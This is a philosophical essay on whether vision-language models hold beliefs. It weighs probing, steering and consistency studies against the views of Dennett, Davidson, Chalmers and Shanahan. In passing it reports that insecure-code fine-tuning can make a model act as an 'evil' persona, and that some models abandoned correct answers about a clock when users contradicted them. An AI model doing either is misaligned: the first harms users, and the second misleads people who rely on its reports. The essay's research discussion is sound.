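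A probe for whether a statement is true of a picture needs both matching and mismatching pairs, so that neither the statement nor the picture is enough to determine the answer. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, come closest to this. They gave four 7-billion-parameter models mismatched pairs, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", along with pairs that agreed. On Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs, a linear probe for agreement became more accurate from layer to layer, reaching nearly 100 per cent in the last ones. Its accuracy peaked later than that of probes for what the picture showed or what the caption said, as we would expect if the network first processes each and then compares them.

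This meets the standard of accuracy, but the probe may have detected whether two labels match rather than whether the caption is true. The team made the captions from category names, so an internal state that only compares "dog" with "cat" would be enough for the probe to succeed. Testing the caption "This is not a photo of a cat" on the dog photograph would separate the two possibilities, because the caption is true but names the wrong animal.

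Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the probe doesn't show that the models use this information properly. They also ran causal tests, in which they multiplied the output of single attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL by ten. Amplifying one head pushed the model towards the picture. This raised correct answers about the picture from 34.5 to 47.5 per cent on another collection, CIFAR-10, but lowered correct answers about the caption from 86.0 to 55.0 per cent on Pascal VOC. Amplifying another head pushed the model towards whichever source the question asked about. The team found these heads on Pascal VOC, and their effects mostly carried over to other collections. But the heads control which source the model reports, so changing them doesn't show what would happen if the state the probe found were switched from "agrees" to "conflicts".

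*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes a more direct test, though for single properties rather than for truth. It shifts the vectors of an object's patches from one concept toward another, say from red toward blue, and counts how often the model's answer changes to match. One established method was good at reading concepts from the vectors but very poor at changing answers. Some changes also had side effects: turning a strawberry blue, for example, might also make the model call it a plum. A trained probe altered what the model called the object four times as often as the paper's own method did.

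Probes trained on facts are also limited because beliefs can be false. If a model mistakes a kennel for a dog, a probe for its beliefs should report a dog. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for LLaVA trained on which objects the model mentioned, whether or not they were in the picture, which allows for false beliefs. But some of the vectors the probe used came from the words of the model's description, so it could detect a dog because the model had already written "dog".

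### Mistakes that come late

Captioning pictures also introduces its own features that correlate with truth, such as an object's position in the caption. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested methods that score each object in a caption for how likely it is to be missing from the picture. They compared these methods with a rule that ignores the picture and only counts how far into the caption the object appears. The rule works because models make more mistakes later in their captions.

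The team tested six open models on 5,000 photographs and measured how often each method scored an object the caption mentioned falsely above one it mentioned correctly. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The best method based on internal signals averaged 81.3 per cent, and the position rule, adjusted for the caption's length, averaged 80.5 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the methods were relying on position. They either deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier, or replaced them with text unrelated to the picture, which left it in roughly the same place. Comparing the two showed that position accounted for about 93 and 98 per cent of the drop in the scores of two methods that measure attention, but 20 and 67 per cent for two methods that compare vectors. So some internal signals contain information beyond position. On a small Gemma 4 model, the best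 of them reached 80.2 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for the position rule.

### The right colour inside, the wrong colour in the answer

A state that tracks the picture may still have no effect on the answer, as the counting experiments suggested for parrots' legs. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common this is for colours, materials and shapes. They used 6,074 photographs and two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. In these models the picture comes before the question in the input, so the picture's vectors can't depend on what the user asks.

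A language model's last step turns a vector into a ranking of all the words in its vocabulary. The team applied this step to the picture's vectors in every layer. For a red traffic light, for example, they calculated the share of other colour words that ranked below "red" in the patches showing the light. A small classifier combined these shares across layers to decide whether the evidence for "red" was present, and another probe checked for evidence of the object. A version of the classifier trained without one colour, material or shape could still detect it, and did so better than the alternatives the team tried.

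In 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's, the probes found the evidence for the right answer. Since the probes sometimes make mistakes, the team also calculated a lower bound:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − P(nothing found) / P(nothing found after adding noise)

Suppose the probes find nothing in 30 per cent of the errors, and in 75 per cent of the same pictures after the team covers the object with noise (the figures are invented). If the probes find nothing in at least 75 per cent of the errors where the evidence is really missing, then at most 0.30/0.75, or 40 per cent, of all the errors lack evidence, and at least 60 per cent have it. The actual lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

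When a model says "green" although its internal state encodes red, that state doesn't control the answer. It therefore fails the standard of use on that occasion, and we can't assume that the model believes the light is red. People also sometimes fail to use what they believe. A man who knows that the baker closes on Mondays may walk there on a Monday, but if somebody asks him what day it is, he will probably turn back. Veikherman and colleagues tried a similar reminder by strengthening the models' attention to the object. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where they had found evidence, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The difference suggests that the models can use the evidence, but about three quarters of those errors remained, even though the reminder relied on outlines that people had drawn around the objects.

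### Stonehenge shown and Stonehenge named

If someone believes that Stonehenge is in England, we expect her to use that belief whether she reads the name or recognises the stones in a photograph. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested whether models can do this. They wrote general-knowledge questions about landmarks, dishes, animals and everyday objects. Each question had one version that named the subject and another that referred only to a picture of it.

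The team kept a question only if the model could identify the subject from the picture and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also dropped questions that the model could answer from a meaningless picture without the name. The remaining questions covered facts that the model had about things it could recognise. Seven models averaged 84.70 per cent accuracy when the question named the subject and the picture was meaningless, but 42.05 per cent when the picture showed the subject and the question didn't name it. The gap was widest in simple arithmetic with a handwritten digit, where accuracy fell from 98.66 per cent with the name to 31.28 per cent with the picture.

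The models seem to fail at connecting the picture to the fact. In one LLaVA model, correct answers began to gain probability in earlier layers than wrong ones. Answers that gained most of their probability after layers 15 to 25, where this model seems to recall facts, were often wrong. Perhaps the network identifies what the picture shows too late to recall the fact. The team also trained probes on the model's states that detected failures with over 92 per cent accuracy and still worked on a different set of questions. These probes predict whether an answer will be right, but they don't identify what the model takes to be true.

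A representationalist should count these results as evidence against the models having beliefs. A belief that Stonehenge is in England ought to combine with recognizing Stonehenge in an image, but in about half the cases it didn't. The stored fact seems tied more to the word "Stonehenge" than to the monument.

But Ashok and colleagues told the models to answer directly. Many current models can reason in writing, so they could first name Stonehenge and then recall the fact from the name. The most capable model in the study was GPT-4V, from 2023, so the gap may be smaller now.

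### Beliefs that guide answers, in text models

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, claim more than any of the image studies do. They looked for one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires that a system's beliefs guide its actions and that the system monitor those beliefs. They tested Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B on text alone, although Gemma 3 also accepts images.

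They define beliefs as representations that emerge inside the model in response to an input, and actions as its final answers. A typical prompt states, citing the Encyclopaedia Britannica, that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then asks who made it. The correct answer is Nissan. While the model reasons in writing, the team copies its internal vectors into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". A vector counts toward Nissan if the text that follows mentions Nissan. To measure which answer dominates, the team takes the share of vectors that count toward the correct answer and subtracts the share that count toward the wrong one. The table gives the median differences for factual questions.

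| What the prompt adds | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models gave the wrong answer more weight when it came from an encyclopaedia than from an anonymous Reddit post, as a person weighing testimony would. The team then took a vector from a point where the rejected answer was readable and added it at later steps. This moved the final scores toward that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. But a case counted as a success if the gap between the two answers' scores merely changed in the right direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026),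 which uses a similar measure, notes that such a change need not alter which answer the model gives.

The models could also report on these states to a limited extent. After seeing 30 labelled examples, they correctly rated an answer's dominance as low, medium or high 34 to 54 per cent of the time, where chance was 33 per cent. When the team asked factual questions and inserted a vector for the wrong answer without changing the text, Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent.

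These results suggest that internal states help determine a text model's answers, but calling those states beliefs is a stretch. A vector from which we can read "Fiat" may be part of the thought that Fiat didn't make the car. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over all of the model's reasoning to reduce this problem, but a model that keeps writing about Fiat will have many such vectors whether or not it accepts that Fiat made the car. We also can't assume that a state formed from a photograph would guide answers in the same way, since recall from pictures was much worse than recall from names.

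### Taking something to be true

Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no knowledge of those animals. Similarly, a probe may extract information from a network that the network itself never uses. As noted earlier, a model treats "There is a dog" as true only if it relies on that claim in its other answers and gives it up when given better evidence.

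We could test both on the photograph of the dog and the kennel. Researchers would find the state that seems to mark "There is a dog" as true and switch it to false. The model should then answer "No" to "Is there a dog?" and "Are there any animals?", and stop warning a user who wants to let a cat out there. Its answer about the colour of the kennel should stay the same. A closer view showing that the dog is plaster should switch the state on its own.

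The state should also distinguish believing from supposing. If a user shows the model an empty kennel and says, "Suppose there were a dog here", the model should work out what would follow, but the state should still mark "There is a dog" as false.

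## Can a model's answers be predicted from beliefs, and whose beliefs would they be?

According to interpretationism, as Goldstein and Lederman (2025) state it, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict what it does well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that such a view requires no particular internal structure. An interpretationist therefore doesn't need to find a state inside the network that marks "There is a dog" as true, and can look for evidence of belief in a wide range of the model's answers.

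### Predicting from beliefs

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains how to choose the beliefs and desires that the intentional stance ascribes. As a rule, we treat a system as believing the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests, and as having the desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose. False beliefs need a special explanation, which appeals mostly to true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he is in a bar, that he is close to the stool, and that he seems to see a snake.

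Suppose a user uploads the photograph of the dog beside its kennel. The dog is in plain view, so we credit the model with believing there is a dog and wanting to answer correctly. We can then predict, without knowing anything about patches or vectors, that it will say there is an animal in the picture and will advise somebody with a dog allergy to keep away. We can't predict its exact words, but Dennett points out that the same is true of a politician, even when we are sure which side he will take.

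Somebody who could do every calculation in the network would predict the exact token probabilities without mentioning beliefs. Dennett considers a similar objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians who could predict people particle by particle. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order, but they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, someone who only calculated token probabilities would miss that "Yes, a brown one" and "There's a dog by the kennel" give the user the same information. For Dennett these patterns are objective, even though we can only see them by adopting the intentional stance.

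### Is prediction too cheap?

Dennett notes that we can predict a lectern's behaviour perfectly by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He doesn't count the lectern as having beliefs, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit, so they gave us no new predictions.

Thermostats are harder to exclude, because supposing that one "believes" the room is cold does predict that it will turn on the boiler. Dennett grants it half a dozen beliefs for the sake of argument, but he thinks they have very little content. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are about the room's temperature only because somebody connected it to a boiler. He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability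 to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do, so it makes more sense to say that it has beliefs about heat in this room.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter condition in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*: a system has genuine beliefs and goals only if they explain a range of behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. One such generalisation covers everything a thermostat does, so he thinks we should not explain its behaviour by beliefs.

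A model that says "dog" whenever it sees a kennel fails this condition, because the kennel rule accounts for all its answers. Such a rule is harder to find for a model that recognises dogs from behind, in cartoons and half hidden under blankets, and that uses this recognition to answer questions about allergies and leads. If the network's whole calculation counted as one mechanical rule, as a critic might argue, people would fail the condition too, because the laws of physics account for everything they do in much the same way.

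Lookup tables raise a different problem. If a program stored a sensible answer to every question about every possible picture, we could predict its answers from beliefs as well as we can predict a person's, even though it only retrieved them. Nobody could build such a program, because the number of possible pictures at Gemma 3's input size of 896 by 896 pixels has about 5.8 million digits. A table of practical size would contain only answers that somebody had foreseen, so it would fail on new pictures. So it is important to test models on pictures and questions that were not in their training data.

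The imaginary table still matters in principle because it separates two versions of interpretationism that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe. On the pure version, a system has beliefs if it can be interpreted as a believer, so the table has beliefs. The supplemented version adds background conditions. It can exclude the table by requiring that a system work out its answers, but checking that requirement means looking inside the system.

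### Early tests of consistency

If a model's answers come from beliefs, they should agree with each other. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, using text models with about 100 million parameters. The largest Gemma 4 model has a few hundred times as many. The models' answers to reworded questions agreed less than 70 per cent of the time. The team also checked whether a model that accepted "A viper is a vertebrate" accepted "A viper has a brain", and the results were mixed. When they changed one of a model's answers by editing its weights, unrelated answers often changed too. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

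Checking for agreement works less well when the believer is unsure. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that a blurred shape is a dog may say "probably a dog" but refuse to bet much on it, and both responses fit that level of confidence.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested directly for degrees of belief by asking whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could predict a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case.

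One of their cases is a 70-year-old man without hypertension or diabetes, who may or may not have chronic kidney disease. Suppose a model's degree of belief that he has it is 0.15 (an invented figure). A bet that wins r points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't is worth taking when z is more than 1/(r + 1). The team chose thresholds and costs to match the bets, so the same number should determine all these answers:

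| Prompt | Say "yes" if z is at least | Answer when z = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen him if the disease is at least 10% likely | 0.10 | Yes |
| Screen him? Missing a case costs 9 times as much as a false alarm | 0.10 | Yes |
| Take a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1? | 0.10 | Yes |
| Take a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1? | 0.20 | No |

Since models don't answer perfectly consistently, Smolin and Wilder let z determine the probability of "yes":

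logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Each prompt has its own estimates of α and β. A "yes" is as likely as a "no" when logit(z) equals −α/β, and β determines how sharply the probability of a "yes" changes around that point. If the two answers are equally likely at z = 0.20 and β is 3, the model accepts the bet 26 per cent of the time at z = 0.15 and 83 per cent at z = 0.30.

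They also required β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without such a restriction, success would mean little, because one number with enough digits can encode any set of answers. Wilder, in *do LLMs have beliefs?*, makes the same point about belief in general: we can make sense of any behaviour if we can attribute strange enough beliefs.

The tests used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients from an American health survey; moments from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf; and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, the model answered 16 prompts, judging how likely something was in three and making a decision in the other 13. Smolin and Wilder estimated the formulas on some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood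 answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

This worked well for the most capable of the nine models. Concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions ordered correctly, was about 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²). Both figures were much lower for weaker models. Replacing z with two hidden numbers didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

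A harder test was to predict decisions of a kind that hadn't been used to estimate the formulas, such as bets when the formulas came from thresholds and costs, or decisions in a new domain. For the best models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. This is good evidence that the formulas capture more than habits tied to particular prompts. In the best models, asking for a probability also predicted decisions over 90 per cent as well as using all the other answers.

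Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about screening. But these models may still have degrees of belief, since their answers to different prompts tended to rise and fall together. Similarly, a person who dislikes gambling might recommend a test but refuse an equivalent bet.

Smolin and Wilder do not try to settle what belief is, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also measured whether answers fit together, not whether they depend on the right thing. The model that relies on kennels would do very well on a picture version of their test. Shown an empty kennel, it would give a high probability of a dog, take the bet and warn the person with the allergy. These answers would be coherent because they all depend on the kennel, even though none depends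 on the dog.

### Would the same work with pictures?

Smolin and Wilder used only text cases. A version with pictures could show a model photographs of varying clarity and ask how likely each is to show a dog, whether to warn someone with a dog allergy, and whether to take various bets. Another version could give the model a photograph in one conversation and an accurate written description of it in another. The answers should be the same when the description covers what the question asks about.

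Models may do worse on such tests, because those that Ashok and colleagues tested often failed to recall from a picture what they could recall from a name. If a model places Stonehenge in England when a user names it but somewhere else when she shows the model a picture of it, no single belief about the monument predicts both answers.

Wording can matter too. In Ben-Levi and colleagues' experiment, a slight rephrasing could decide whether a model described a missing picture. An interpretationist can treat a consistent mistake about a parrot's legs as a false belief, but it is harder to find any belief behind answers that change with irrelevant details of the question.

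### The weights, the hardware or the conversation

We can ask who holds these beliefs even if we don't take them to be literal beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs". He says a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Chalmers prefers this term because most philosophers don't think that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief.

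*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for denying that we talk to the model itself. A model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may run partly in New York and partly in Texas, and a single chip may process many people's conversations at once.

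The remaining option is to attribute the beliefs to something tied to a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin favour the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware. Chalmers prefers the thread, which can continue when the service switches to another model partway through. Suppose one model examines a photograph and tells the user that the dog is made of plaster, and a second model then takes over the conversation. According to Chalmers, the user is still talking to the same thing, whereas on the instance view she is talking to a new one that has the first one's words in its input.

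Beckmann and Butlin base their case on how attention works. As the network processes each token, every attention head stores two vectors: a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information. When the network processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find the relevant values. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 stored values (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each made up of 128 numbers.

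The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing persists through a conversation except in our imagination. He thinks that only the transcript and the weights connect one step to the next, and that this is too little to make a single lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored vectors connect the steps far more richly than a transcript could. If someone asks a model several questions about a dog in a picture, the same stored vectors can contribute to its first answer and its tenth.

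Their reply is less decisive than the numbers make it seem. A program could delete the stored vectors and recompute them from the photograph, the transcript and the weights, so the vectors add no information to those three. But the vectors do support the instance view when the model changes. The second model ordinarily can't use the first one's vectors, so it has to process the photograph itself and may mistake the plaster dog for a real one.

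### How much do conversations differ?

Smolin and Wilder also measured how far separate conversations with the same model share a degree of belief. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each domain and had each model reason in writing about every case five times. They then started five new runs from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in each run, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

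Typically, about half of the variation among a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it started from. In a second experiment, the team gave the model all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. They predicted some answers better from others that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Predictions from answers that followed different reasoning were still usually fairly good.

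These results suggest that we should ascribe some beliefs to the weights and others to the conversation. If a model relies on "Dogs usually have four legs" in nearly every conversation, we can naturally ascribe the belief to the model in general, whereas a user's remark that her dog is plaster affects only one conversation. But the small models' answers about blue strawberries showed that we should check whether a belief that seems general really is.

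### The character the model plays

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues suggest another candidate, the character that a chatbot plays. They say we can talk about the character's beliefs without thinking of the underlying system as a person. They compare the model to an improvising actor because it doesn't commit to one character at the start. At any point, many characters would fit the conversation so far, some better than others, and the rest of the conversation narrows them down.

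Suppose a user asks a model to speak as a cat that has never met a dog, then shows it a photograph of a dog. The model replies that the photograph shows a very large cat. The character believes that the animal is a cat, but this tells us little about what the system takes the photograph to show. If the user interrupts the game to ask whether she can safely let her rabbit out, and the model warns her about the dog, we have a reason to ascribe the belief that the animal is a dog to something other than the character. Similarly, a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone will still eat it, because she believes it is a banana.

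It is harder to say whose beliefs are involved when nobody has asked the model to play a character. The model then normally answers as a helpful assistant, a persona that its developers shaped through training and instructions. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that even the assistant is a fictional character that the model generates. On that view, we can use the assistant's beliefs to predict what it will say, as we can with a character in a novel, without supposing that the model has those beliefs.

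Beckmann and Butlin take personas more seriously as candidates for having minds, because there is evidence that personas have stable causes inside the network. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code can make it behave like an "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also found directions in a network's vectors that correspond to such personas. The believer might therefore be a persona within one conversation, or a persona that the model takes on in many. Beckmann and Butlin argue that neither view can easily be dismissed, and they do not choose between these two candidates and the virtual instance.

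Dung and Thormann (2026) ask what evidence would distinguish role play from genuine agency. For beliefs, the rabbit example suggests looking for conflicting answers. We recognise the cat's belief as pretence because other answers fit a different belief. If researchers looked for a similar conflict with the assistant's report of a dog and never found one, an interpretationist would have no reason to treat that report as pretence. The system's behaviour would then give us reason to ascribe only the assistant's beliefs.

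### A system that keeps notes

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a case for attributing beliefs to the deployed system. They discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans as sentences. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where one agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met the other residents, invited them, asked what they would like to do, and used their replies to plan the party. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

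In their view, the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file, because the language model retrieves the sentence and uses it to decide what to do. The file alone isn't a believer. Suppose an agent with a camera writes on Monday that the dog by the gate is plaster, and on Tuesday uses the note to tell a delivery driver that the gate is safe. The belief would then outlast a conversation, and it might even survive if engineers replaced the language model but kept the file.

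### Five legs in the encoder, four in the answer

Suppose a model is shown a picture of a five-legged dog and says it has four legs, but a probe finds that the model's image encoder has registered all five. The encoder alone isn't a good candidate for the believer, just as a person's retina isn't. An interpretationist would look at how the whole system behaves in the rest of the conversation. We could ask the model to number the legs in the picture, say whether anything looks odd, and work out how many boots the dog needs.

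If the model numbers four legs, notices nothing odd and recommends four boots, the belief that the dog has four legs predicts its behaviour best. That belief is false, and the information in the encoder doesn't change this, because it has no effect on what the model does. If the model numbers five legs and recommends five boots, it is better to say that it believes there are five and to explain its answer of "four" some other way, perhaps by a desire to give the expected answer. An interpretationist needs the other questions because a single answer can't distinguish a false belief from such a desire.

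The answers might also divide evenly, if the model numbers five legs but reports nothing odd and recommends four boots. Dennett thinks people's beliefs sometimes break down in this way, as when somebody deceives himself. He holds that there is then no fact about exactly what the person believes, and that whether someone is in this state is an objective matter. A stricter realist would insist that the model has one belief or the other, even if its behaviour doesn't reveal which.

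We may also ascribe different beliefs to different candidates. If the user asked for a character who only recites textbook facts, "four" may express the character's belief about the dog, while the conversation as a whole gives us reason to ascribe a belief that the dog has five legs. A deployed system might run a separate program that counts the legs and corrects the model's draft before the user sees it. If the system also orders five boots, we can predict its behavior from a belief that the dog has five legs, even though the model wrote "four".

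## Does belief in the full sense need a body and a shared world?

A system that orders five boots has acted on what it takes the picture to show. But it has never met the dog, or looked at it alongside someone else. Some philosophers think this matters more than anything we could find in the system's answers or weights. Donald Davidson sets an especially demanding condition in his essay collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), where he argues that nothing can have beliefs unless it communicates with another creature about a world they share.

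### A dog at the wrong tree

The 1982 essay "Rational Animals" discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm held that we could rightly say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson doubts that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, and we could find out by asking. Nothing the dog does distinguishes these two beliefs. Davidson adds that thinking of something as a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, for example that they grow and can burn. He grants that these points suggest only that there can't be much thought without language.

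To show that there can be none, he argues in two steps:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief, which includes understanding that what it takes to be so might not be so.
2. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

Davidson supports the first step with an example about surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and finds nothing. A loud noise could startle a creature that had no beliefs, but to be surprised about the coin, the man has to notice that what he believed a moment ago was false, and that is a belief about a belief. Davidson thinks that a creature can't have one belief without having others, and that any creature with enough of them must be capable of this kind of surprise. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp instead of the sun has made a mistake of a kind, but it can't think that it has, so we don't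 credit it with a belief.

A terrier is a harder case than the sunflower. When it looks for its ball behind the sofa, finds nothing, and goes to search the garden, it gives up one expectation and tries another. Davidson accepts that someone could stop believing something without being surprised, since surprise requires the further thought that the old belief was wrong. But then we need a reason to think that only creatures capable of this further thought could have had the old belief.

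### Two lines of sight

Davidson explains the second step with an analogy. If he were bolted to the ground, he could often tell which direction an object was in but not how far away it was, because one viewpoint gives only a line. A second viewpoint gives another line, and the object is where they cross. He thinks two creatures get their idea of how things objectively are in a similar way, by responding to the same object and talking to each other, and he calls this triangulation.

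In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), Davidson also uses triangulation to explain what a thought is about. When a small girl says "dog" as a dog walks past, the causes of her word include the dog, the light it reflects and the image on her retina. If we consider her alone, it is unclear which of these the word is about. But her father is looking at the dog too. The dog affects them both, while the image on her retina does not affect him, so the two chains of causes meet at the dog. He is pleased when she says "dog" about a dog and corrects her when she says it about a cat. His corrections give her a standard for using the word other than her own inclination to say it.

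But common causes alone don't single out the dog, because the dog's mother is also a cause of both responses. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, which discusses a book on Davidson's argument, takes up a more general worry. If one creature by itself can't have thoughts about anything, it isn't obvious how adding a second creature in the same position would help.

Davidson's analogy also seems to leave room for a solitary believer, because someone who isn't bolted down can get the second line by walking. A castaway might take a rock for a dog, then walk round it and see that it is a rock. He would appear to have discovered alone that things aren't always as they look. Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to show that only communication could give someone the idea of objective truth, and he offers the analogy in place of a proof.

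A vision-language model has part of such a triangle, because the photographs in its training data affected both the model and the people who captioned them. But the caption writers never react to the model's output, whereas a user looking at the same photograph does. If she objects that the dog is made of plaster and the model re-examines the picture, each responds to the picture and to the other, and neither needs to move to do so. The models that gave up a correct answer about a visible clock when a user contradicted them responded to the user but hardly to the clock.

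Davidson's condition is therefore hard for dogs to meet, because they have no language, and may be surprisingly easy for chatbots. A chatbot readily writes "I was mistaken", and Davidson holds that communicating in language is enough to show a grasp of the difference between what someone believes and what is true. But he could deny that the chatbot's sentence is communication if the chatbot and the user weren't responding to the same things. He declined to say whether computers' origin is the only thing that keeps them from being rational.

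### Settling a disagreement

Shanahan also writes of "triangulating" on objective reality, by which he means that people who disagree can consult the world and update their beliefs. He explains in a footnote that he is asking what has to be true of a system before we can take a sentence it generates to express a belief, whereas Davidson asks whether a creature without language could believe anything. Shanahan can therefore allow that Malcolm's dog has beliefs. In his later clarification, he includes other animals as well as people among the active creatures to which talk of belief naturally applies.

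Two people who disagree about whether a pot is full can settle the question by looking inside. They can do this even if they didn't get their idea of error from each other, so Shanahan's condition can hold even if Davidson's argument fails.

### Babies and patients

A baby who sees her father hide a toy under a cloth lifts the cloth to get it. On Davidson's view, she has no belief about where the toy is, because she can't yet talk. He admits that we often have no better way to explain the behaviour of creatures without language than to ascribe beliefs to them. But he points out that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain what one does than to say it wants to destroy an aeroplane, and this person would be wrong.

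The comparison is less convincing for the baby. We can replace the missile's supposed desire with the desires of the people who built it, but nobody built the baby to look for toys. We can be more confident that she thinks the toy is under the cloth than that every step of Davidson's argument is sound. Shanahan's condition gives a more plausible result, since the baby will look elsewhere if the toy isn't there, and the dog will leave the oak once it sees the cat in the maple.

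Evidence from people who lose their language also counts against Davidson. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews research on severe aphasia, in which brain damage destroys much of a person's ability to use language. These patients can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people think. A person can therefore keep the concept of belief after losing language. Davidson could reply that the patients acquired the concept by talking when they were young, but he would have to give up the claim that a thinker must currently have language.

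Other patients keep their language but can't move. A paralysed woman can't walk over to the pot of water in Shanahan's example, but if a nurse tilts it towards her, she can see that it is full, and she will change her mind when the nurse empties it. If she can't even blink, nobody can settle a disagreement with her, but she can still change her mind silently. Evidence has to reach her for her to update her beliefs, but she doesn't have to be able to go and get it.

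In this respect the woman is like a vision-language model that gets another picture only when a user sends one. If immobility doesn't count against her having beliefs, it can't count against the model having them either. She did spend years moving about, but people with severe paralysis from birth also learn to understand speech and form beliefs. Another difference is that she receives a continuous stream of sights and sounds, whereas the model may get one photograph.

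### Thinking without any senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether something that had never had any senses could think. No known human case settles the question. Even Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could touch, smell and taste, and she had been able to see and hear as an infant. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born without any senses would never become able to think. But that is a claim about human development, and he is asking what is possible for any thinker.

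Chalmers calls a being that thinks but has never sensed anything, and has no mental images, a pure thinker. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described something close to this, a man who comes into existence floating in the air, seeing and touching nothing, and who would still affirm that he exists. Chalmers begins with a computer system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to imagine such a system without contradiction. According to Chalmers, what we can imagine in this way is possible unless there is some reason to think otherwise, so he looks for such reasons.

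Some philosophers and psychologists say that concepts consist partly of sensory representations, or that thinking consists partly of bodily processes or motor action. If such claims held for every thought, a system without senses or a body could not think. Chalmers finds the claims plausible for some thoughts but not for all. The concept of red may well depend on seeing red, but it is much harder to say how the concept of two depends on the senses.

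Davidson's argument would also undermine the claim that a pure thinker could have beliefs, since a pure thinker has nobody to talk to. But triangulation works best for thoughts about things like dogs, which can affect two people at once. The number two doesn't affect anyone in that way, so it is unclear what the shared object would be.

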